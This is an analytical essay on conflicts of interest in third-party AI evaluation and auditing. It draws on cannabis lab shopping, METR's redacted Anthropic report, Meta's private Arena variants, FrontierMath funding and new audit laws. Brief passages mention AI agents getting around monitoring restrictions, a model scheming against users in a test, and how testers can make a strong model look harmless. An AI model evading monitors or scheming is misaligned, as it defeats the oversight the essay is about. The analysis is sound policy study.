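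METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

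Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect the report's conclusions. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which includes a similar statement with a few noted exceptions.

| METR's assessment | What METR examined | Effect of the developer's control over publication |
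|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | An OpenAI model, including its reasoning | Redactions did not affect the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No other important redactions beyond those noted in the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | An OpenAI model, through an API | Review did not change the conclusions |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

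Four assessments on different subjects are too few to establish a trend, but there is a reason to expect one. When an evaluator sees more inside a company, more of its evidence is non-public, so a right to redact non-public information covers more of that evidence. Embedding evaluators in companies may therefore improve what they know faster than it improves what the public can check.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible because the evidence included details of training methods, computing power and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The redacted report was not flattering either. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for rapid acceleration than the published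 evidence does. METR was more cautious, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot tell which account is right without seeing that material.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's assessment of risks from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

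A fully captured evaluator would not have published these reviews. Anthropic also gave METR more access after the May criticism, which is the opposite of lab shopping. This is weaker evidence against subtler forms of capture, because both disputes concerned arguments and thresholds, and METR had no power to delay a model. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would respond as calmly to a finding that threatened an important release.

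### Whether evaluators should work inside developers

Charnock and colleagues' main argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that some risks are invisible from outside. An evaluator with only an API cannot tell whether a company's monitors cover all of its AI agents, whether anyone reads the alerts, or whether an agent could get around its restrictions. Someone on site can question staff and follow up on surprises. Working on site can also be more secure than sending sensitive material out, and evaluators who already know the systems can respond faster after an incident. The flaws METR found at Anthropic and OpenAI support this argument.

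The proposal would require the developer to give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and to explain any refusal. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under a "narrowly defined right", but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction was material. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board or a similar body, and to government if other routes failed.

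METR's terms at Anthropic meet some of these conditions. For example, METR could tell readers what kind of evidence was missing. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a much broader right than Charnock and colleagues recommend, and only people who have seen the evidence can judge whether Anthropic used that right sparingly.

Kalkar and colleagues worry about who sets such conditions. They argue that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that embedding evaluators on those companies' terms could make this reliance seem normal. Evaluators might come to serve developers' needs rather than those of the public or of businesses that use AI. Familiarity is also a risk, as it may be when auditors return to the same factory, because embedded evaluators are at the developer every day.

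Supporters of embedding point to bank examiners and to inspectors in nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, who also work on site. Those inspectors have a legal right to enter, but Anthropic can end METR's access, as Gyges points out, and METR could do little except say so publicly. That would embarrass Anthropic after such a prominent promise, but the prospect of embarrassment would protect METR only while people were paying attention.

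## How far the comparison with cannabis testing holds for AI

Outsiders can rarely repeat a dangerous-capability test, especially one on an unreleased model, so the best-documented AI parallels to lab shopping come from public tests of how capable models are.

### Llama 4 and Meta's private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using a method similar to those that rate players of competitive games.

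In April 2025, users questioned the high position of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on the LMArena leaderboard. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and said Meta should have made clear that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement had credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), the released results showed that this version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

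The version that Meta let people download did much worse. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it ranked below several older rivals, and quoted a user who had found it in 32nd place. The Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not say that the downloadable model would score differently. A cannabis grower could similarly send the laboratory its strongest buds and sell the rest of the crop with those buds' test results.

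Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun claimed almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

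Meta had also tried many versions on the Arena before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) analysed data on two million Arena contests and collected live contests to identify unreleased models. They found 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. According to the paper's conference version, one developer tested 27 private variants before making a single model public, which ranked second.

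In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer that tried 20 variants and published the best gained about 50 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The researchers also tested this for real by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed a Cohere model to users less often than its rivals.

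LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena said the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said even that gain fades as users cast fresh votes on the released model. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to start marking a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

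LMArena added that the gap between the two identical models was within the margin of error. It was, but a developer that picks its best score benefits from this kind of error. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. More votes would reduce the error, which may be why LMArena's estimate is lower. Some of the gain from trying variants is also real, because the winner may be the model that users like best. Willison was still disappointed that LMArena had not addressed the main point, that developers could submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the highest scorer.

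In this dispute, which did not concern a fee, developers gained an advantage by choosing which results the public saw, as bond issuers do in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, while other leading models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). On the same day, Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark for the first time.

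Mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided ordinary online tools to prevent leaks. Many did not know that OpenAI was involved, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that drew wider attention to the matter.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and would have the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more systematically.

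Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said on LessWrong that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that a set of problems OpenAI had not seen allowed independent checks. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that this set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score, though the mathematician personally believed it. Commenters on the post pointed out that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could use them to compare versions of a model during development, which its competitors could not do.

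When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025) explains in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's earlier, higher figure came from a pre-release version and that the set of problems had since changed. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had gamed the test. But by publishing it, Epoch AI showed that it was willing to report an unflattering result about its funder, which its contract allowed.

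Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Its current results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Capability scores and danger findings

The Chatbot Arena, Llama 4 and FrontierMath cases all concern capability scores, which the developers wanted to be high. None of them shows that a fee changed an evaluator's result, let alone that a paid evaluator hid a danger.

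Epoch AI found no clear sign that developers exaggerate their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It compared the published scores for eight developers' models with its own test results. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the published scores averaged less than one percentage point higher. The comparison covered only one model per developer, and its standard errors of two to three points could hide a small bias, but inflation on the scale found in Colorado's cannabis labels would have been obvious. However, outsiders can rerun GPQA, so a developer that lied about its score would risk quick exposure.

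Evaluation reports contain little to help readers spot a captured evaluator. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 reports on AI models, some by developers and some by outside testers, on how fully they explained the evaluation's context. Information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid scored an average of 0.15 out of 2. Three reports gave a minimal account and the other 17 gave none. The fact that no case of hidden danger is known is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

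A developer usually wants its model to score high on coding and reasoning but low on hacking or weapons. Distortion is more likely in the hacking and weapons tests than in cannabis potency testing, because a low score is easier to produce than a high one. A tester cannot make a weak model solve hard problems without cheating, but it can make a strong model look harmless by trying fewer prompts, giving the model poorer tools or stopping early. Such shortcuts may not look suspicious, since Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days, and have a fraction of the developer's computing power and staff.

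Developers' desire for high capability scores gives outsiders one useful check. A model that is excellent at writing and debugging software is probably also good at finding flaws to exploit, so a developer that advertises record coding scores will struggle to persuade anyone that its model is useless to hackers. The check is weaker for biological weapons, because ordinary benchmarks may not measure the relevant practical knowledge, and it doesn't help outsiders judge whether a model's safeguards work.

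### The lack of an agreed measurement

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the true amount of a substance that a cannabis laboratory tries to measure. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators use different threat models, scoring rules and procedures, and that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. The criteria for passing a test are often unstated. Many evaluations also depend on private prompts or specialist skill, so others cannot repeat them.

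Measurement is difficult even in mathematics, where each problem has a right answer. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

Evaluators may also agree on what a model did but disagree about what it means. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht compares this to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. If a model schemes against its users in a test, people who already feared scheming take this as confirmation, while sceptics reply that the researchers prompted it to scheme. An evaluator that wanted to please its client could choose the milder reading and defend it honestly.

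AI testing has no agreed measurement, which probably raises the risk more than any other difference from cannabis testing. Retesting a model cannot show which of several honest testers was right. If nobody can establish that a finding was wrong, the chance of getting caught (p in the inflation condition) is close to zero. Researchers also cannot repeat Zoorob's study for AI, because evaluators produce too few results and have no common scale on which results might bunch.

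Most tests of an AI model's dangers have no commercial threshold comparable to 20% THC in cannabis. This partly reduces the risk of biased results, because a tester often has no exact number to aim for. Laws or company policies that tied a model's release to a particular score would create such a target.

### Few developers and few evaluators

AI evaluators have far fewer potential clients than cannabis laboratories do, which increases the pressure on them to soften their findings. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. Adan and colleagues note that people who test models without an agreement also risk losing access or facing legal threats.

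Evaluators are also scarce, which makes ordinary lab shopping harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Many evaluators specialise, as SecureBio does in biological risks and Apollo Research does in deception. A developer that dislikes one biology evaluator's conclusions therefore has few others to try, and outsiders may notice if a familiar evaluator disappears from its system cards.

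Still, a cannabis grower generally needs a pass before it can sell, whereas an AI developer can often avoid outside testing. When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required new models to achieve particular evaluation results before release. A developer that can release its model whatever the result has less reason to seek a false pass. This lowers the risk of capture for now, but it also means an honest warning from a tester may have no effect.

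### Changes after testing

An accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers give models further training, alter them to run more cheaply, or change how several copies work together in a product. They often do so without first giving outside evaluators a chance to test the new version. Cannabis also changes after testing, but it usually takes months to lose much of its THC.

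Such changes raise the risk of misleading results even when the evaluator is honest, because a developer can publish a sound report about one version and sell another. They also provide a possible innocent explanation for almost any discrepancy. With o3, for example, outsiders could not easily tell how much of the fall from 25% to 10% came from changes to the model and how much from the new set of problems.

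AI models are easier to sample than cannabis in one respect, because copies of a model file are identical while buds from the same plant differ in strength. A developer that hands over the right file therefore cannot accidentally supply an unrepresentative sample, but the evaluator still has to confirm that it received the right file.

### Evaluators with a mission

Many people who evaluate AI chose the work because they fear the technology could cause a catastrophe, which makes them less likely to hide a danger for a developer's benefit. A nonprofit funded by donations can also keep operating after an honest report that might drive away a commercial laboratory's clients. The nonprofit's donors and staff might well leave if it began to approve whatever developers sent it.

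An evaluator's mission can also create a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues write that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which evaluators can manage through disclosure and recusal. Leicht notes that some funders of prominent evaluators also support policy groups that campaign for wider use of evaluations, so these groups can appear to be lobbying for work for the evaluators. Leicht also cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and had a role in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The dual role eventually ended, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced political support for the bill somewhat.

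These motives would tend to make an evaluator exaggerate danger. They may not offset its dependence on developers, because it could overstate the risks of AI in general and still be tactful about a company whose next model it wants to test.

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators are not independent at all. It lists senior people at METR and Britain's AISI who came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and reports that unnamed insiders said they could not publicly criticise AI companies without losing access to the companies' models. The insiders' claim is hard to check, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic and kept its access. A commenter on the essay replied that expertise is rare, that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee, and that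 critics should judge evaluators by their decisions rather than their associations.

### Alarming results as publicity

Cannabis growers gain nothing from a failed mould test, but an AI developer can benefit from a frightening result. Leicht argues that showing a model can plan deceptively or help with cyberattacks also advertises the model's capabilities and supports the company's claim to be close to human-level AI. Evaluators benefit too, because dramatic findings get them noticed in the press and on social media. A headline about a model that misbehaved in 1% of trials may attract almost as much attention as one about a model that misbehaved in half of them.

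This lowers the risk that a developer will suppress evidence of an impressive but dangerous ability. It also raises the risk of exaggeration. Leicht thinks it favours tests of what a model can do over tests of how often it misbehaves in normal use. Developers can encourage this preference through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards.

Developers have much less to gain from publicity about failures that make them look careless, such as weak safeguards or poor security. The flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring systems, for instance, would not have helped Anthropic sell Claude. Evaluators of safeguards are therefore more like laboratories that test cannabis for mould, because in both cases the client gains little from bad news.

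### Who should have to prove what

Some critics object to the arrangement no matter how independent the evaluators are. The ControlAI adviser's essay argues that evaluation puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it lets companies proceed unless someone else can show that a particular model is dangerous. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The essay concludes that companies should have to prove their research is safe before they continue.

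The essay also points out that AISI does not claim to certify any system as safe, so a clean evaluation cannot establish safety. The author knew of no case where an outside evaluation had forced a company to delay or restrict a model, and thought the money and attention would do more good in a campaign for binding rules.

Several commenters disagreed, citing laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and arguing that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist. One compared the situation to American drug regulation. Congress did not require companies to prove that their drugs were both safe and effective until 1962, when it built on earlier laws after a disaster caused a public outcry. On this view, today's voluntary evaluations could lead to a system in which developers bear the burden of proof.

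These replies are a good answer to the charge that evaluations are useless, but they don't justify letting companies proceed in the meantime. It is also unclear whether voluntary testing makes stricter rules more likely. Leicht worries that it may do the opposite, because each alarming result that a developer ignores without visible harm makes the next one easier to dismiss.

Moving the burden of proof to developers would not remove the conflict of interest either. If a company needed a favourable report to release a model, it would have a much stronger reason to find a lenient evaluator. AI developers would then be in nearly the same position as cannabis growers. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators be free to report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information.

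## Laws that let developers choose and pay their auditors

Governments are starting to require outside audits of AI developers, but mostly let the developers hire the auditors. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California has passed two laws on auditors' independence. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI developers or systems.

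| Measure | Who chooses and pays | Banned ties | What becomes public | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A financial interest of either party in the other; fees that depend on the result | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The client, if it wants an IVO | Fees that depend on the result; operational or management dependence | The state's criteria for IVOs | Criteria due by January 2028 |
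| California AB 1405 | The client, if it wants an audit | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; seeking a job with the client during the audit | The auditor's registration details | January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | The developer | The same as in Illinois | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessments | The developer chooses a licensed IVO; the bill doesn't say who pays | Left to regulators, but an IVO must show independence from the AI industry | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets a licence |

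### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislators considered an audit clause for their own law, the RAISE Act, but dropped it. New York and California ask large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate.

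Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main safety duties. One of these is to follow the developer's own safety framework, so much of the audit checks the company against rules it wrote. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site or forbid taking notes or copies.

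The duty to publish the report within 30 days is the law's strongest protection against lab shopping. An Illinois developer will not be able to withhold a critical annual audit the way a bond issuer may be able to hide an unfavourable rating.

The law places fewer limits on what happens before the audit. A developer can interview several firms and choose the one that seems most lenient. It can also commission a private trial audit, fix whatever the trial finds, and publish only the official audit that follows. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers to start evaluating possible auditors now. This is sensible because few firms understand both auditing and frontier AI, but it could also show a developer which firms are likely to be strict.

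A developer may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This right is narrower than Anthropic's right to redact METR's November report, but companies may regard most details of how they train and test models as trade secrets, so the difference could be small in practice. Under the audit provision, even the state agency and the attorney general receive only a redacted copy.

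Illinois will also charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of administering the law. The state could have paid auditors out of such fees, but it left each developer to pay its own auditor.

### California, Connecticut and the European Union

California's SB 813 became law, despite an earlier report that it had failed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the legislative record, lists it as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes. The governor approved it on 9 September, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

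SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO's operations and management are independent of that company, and whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. Anthropic's standard for evaluators, announced in October, goes further and rules out financial dependence as well.

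An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a much stronger reason to find a lenient verifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a bill that offered civil immunity for harms caused by AI models that an approved private body had certified. The legislature's digest describes a narrower protection, under which a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care and an injured person could try to rebut that presumption. Either way, a certificate could have saved a developer a lot of money in lawsuits. The final law offers no such protection and treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

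The final law also doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. This removes most of the reason to seek a false pass, but it leaves IVOs without guaranteed customers, so a new IVO might be under more pressure to please the few companies that volunteer.

The governor signed AB 1405 with SB 813. Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before selling audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* explains that the registry would help identify reliable auditors if the state later made audits compulsory. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed the bill.

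The registry will list each auditor's qualifications and methods, and members of the public will be able to report misconduct. But the auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. A company could commission audits from three registered auditors and publish only the most favorable one. It's also unclear how much of today's evaluation work the law will cover. It defines a covered audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, or systems", and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may not fit that definition.

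Connecticut is trying the idea on a smaller scale, with a pilot for up to five IVOs. With so few, developers would have less opportunity to shop around, and the state could compare the IVOs' work more closely. But even a small group could compete on leniency, as the three main credit rating agencies seem to have done.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers tests of models rather than audits of companies. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, and they choose the evaluators themselves. They can skip external testing if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means developers lose little if the supply doesn't grow.

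### The FRONTIER Act

Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Another sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill. In December, Hashim and colleagues counted it among three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

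The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require annual compliance audits of "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The audit rules closely follow Illinois's. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

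The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, which the bill defines as a level of protection at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A compliance audit leaves this question out. Honest assessors will usually agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, but they may disagree widely on whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster. As in the theory of ratings shopping, the developer gains more from choosing its assessor when honest assessors disagree.

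At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether they were adequate. Officials could read the unredacted report, review redactions that seemed too broad, and order further assessments to reproduce earlier findings. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

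These powers would fix some weaknesses in current arrangements. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic's research, but no official had a right to see the evidence that Anthropic removed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could still hide such evidence from the public, but not from the government.

The bill is less consistent about the penalties for a bad assessment. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not followed its recommendations. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing many minor warnings.

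But the bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An American IVO that was merely negligent, as French courts found TÜV Rheinland to have been, would owe its victims nothing. In the inflation condition, immunity lowers F, the penalty for getting caught, so most of the deterrence has to come from L, the future profit that an IVO would lose with its licence.

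Without the immunity, many organisations might refuse the work, because a single disaster could cause damages far beyond what a small evaluator could pay. A cap on damages, or immunity only for IVOs that had taken reasonable care, would preserve more of the incentive to test carefully.

Regulators would also have to decide what "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" means. Very few companies would meet the thresholds for IVO assessment, so an IVO that specialised in this work could depend on two or three of them for nearly all of its income. A strict reading of the phrase would disqualify any such IVO, while a loose one might exclude only IVOs that developers own or run. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on threats to IVOs' independence.

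### What independence rules can prevent

A ban on financial interests stops an auditor from profiting when its report raises a developer's share price. It is easy to enforce for shares, because ownership is recorded. Illinois's audit provision doesn't specify whether business partnerships, such as Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic, would amount to a "financial interest in the other party". AB 1405 is broader, as it covers any "financial, business, employment, or other interest" that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

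Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove an auditor's incentive to be lenient, because the developer still decides whether to rehire it. Suppose an auditor makes $500,000 in profit from each annual audit. The developer has a 90% chance of keeping the auditor for another five years after a clean report, but only a 50% chance after a critical one. The fee for this year's audit is the same in both cases, but the auditor's expected future profit is $2.25 million after a clean report and $1.25 million after a critical one. The auditor can therefore expect to make $1 million more by being lenient, which is twice its profit from this year's audit.

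If getting caught would cost the auditor $5 million in fines and lost business, honesty would pay only if the chance of detection were above 20%. The developer would never need to put a bonus for a clean report in the contract, or even mention one. A legislature could ban explicit threats to replace a critical auditor, but a developer can always say that it wanted a cheaper firm or a fresh perspective. Rotating auditors reduces the incentive to please the developer by limiting how long the relationship can last.

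Consulting work can make the problem worse. If the same auditor also earned $2 million a year in profit from consulting for the developer, and would lose both contracts together, leniency would be worth $5 million to it. The same $5 million penalty would offset that gain only if the auditor were certain to get caught.

AB 1405 prohibits auditors from evaluating systems or controls that they helped to design or run. This addresses a different problem, people's tendency to overlook faults in their own work. An auditor could still sell the client unrelated services, unless the state decided that the contracts were large enough to impair the auditor's independence. A complete ban on consulting for audit clients would be easier to enforce, but it would keep out large consulting firms, which are among the few organisations that could quickly assign hundreds of people to AI audits.

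Earlier versions of California's AB 1405 would have prevented auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer right after finishing a favourable audit. A separate 12-month rule in the law stops a developer's former employees from auditing work they were recently responsible for.

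Evaluators are already scarce, and the longer ban would have deterred some good candidates from auditing by closing off other jobs for a year. A compromise would be to apply the ban only to senior staff who sign the report, and to pay them while it lasts.

Registers of conflicts help outsiders notice hidden relationships. In Illinois, the audit report must list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. But the law doesn't require the report to include how much of the auditor's income comes from the developer, which may be the most important fact. California's IVOs must report changes in the funding sources that bear on their independence, but only once a year and only to the agency and the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring IVOs to report where their revenue comes from.

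If auditors published the share of their income that came from each developer, readers could see which firms would close if they lost their largest client. They could also see whether developers tended to drop auditors after critical reports. Such a pattern would take years to establish because there are only a handful of large developers, but a single unexplained dismissal would be a useful warning.

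The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions (AEF-1) cover problems that a ban on shares or bonuses can't address. For example, its terms on time and access would make it harder for a developer to get a reassuring result by allowing only three days for testing. But AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, and an evaluator that insists on it may lose work to one that doesn't. AEF-1 would be more effective if laws required developers to accept the same terms from every evaluator.

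*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, takes this approach, recommending standard contract terms, disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Standard terms would prevent auditors from competing by offering developers shorter investigations or more control over publication. Auditors could still compete on how they interpret the evidence, which no contract can standardise completely. Brundage and colleagues also suggest exploring other ways to pay auditors, which implies that they don't expect rules of conduct to be enough.

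### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that government agencies don't know enough about AI to do the work themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this argument in their proposal for "regulatory markets". The government would decide what level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to buy regulatory services from one of these licensees but could choose which. The private regulators would then compete to find better and cheaper ways to meet the government's goals.

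Private verifiers can usually pay more than agencies, hire faster, and replace an outdated test without waiting for new regulations. The FRONTIER Act would use these advantages by having each applicant for a licence propose its own tests and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The government could revoke the licence if technology made those tests or methods obsolete. This is a reasonable response to how quickly AI changes, because if Congress wrote a particular test into law, developers could be training models to pass it before the law took effect.

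A competitive market could also reduce the harm from one verifier's mistakes. If the government relied on a single agency with a poor test for cyberattack skills, the test's flaws would affect the assessment of every model. Verifiers with different methods might notice different dangers, and regulators could learn from their disagreements where the science is weak.

Verifiers would compete for developers' business, but accurate verification would mostly benefit other people. A developer might choose a verifier because it is technically better and finds dangerous flaws early, or because it is quick, cheap and lenient. Competition among New York's emissions-testing stations appears to have led to more false passes, even though the state licensed them all. The stations all used the same test, so they had less room for lenient judgement than AI verifiers would have.

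Defenders of regulatory markets can reply that a regulator would watch verifiers much more closely than New York watched more than 11,000 testing stations. Officials could read every report from five or ten IVOs, compare their standards, and investigate any that attracted clients by being lenient. They wouldn't need to know how to design every test, because it's often easier to find faults in someone else's work than to do the work yourself.

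This reply is persuasive only if the government employs people who can recognise a weak assessment. Otherwise, the government would depend on verifiers' advice about which verifiers to trust. The FRONTIER Act would let regulators form expert panels to advise on licences, and California's agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These people have the necessary knowledge, but many of them have an interest in how strict the verifiers are. The government would therefore still need some technical experts of its own, though a market for verifiers would let it employ fewer.

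A shortage of auditors may also limit competition for several years. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to shrink the pool of suitable auditors significantly in the short term. Traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Relaxing the independence rules to attract more firms would allow competition sooner, but it would also admit the firms with the most to gain from pleasing developers.

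## Rotation, single-laboratory rules and registers of tests

A developer gains less from choosing its own evaluator if it has to change evaluators periodically, use only one for each model, or announce every evaluation before it starts. Company auditors have worked under rotation rules for decades, Massachusetts imposed a single-laboratory rule on cannabis growers in 2025, and medical researchers register their trials in advance.

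### Changing the firm or changing the partner

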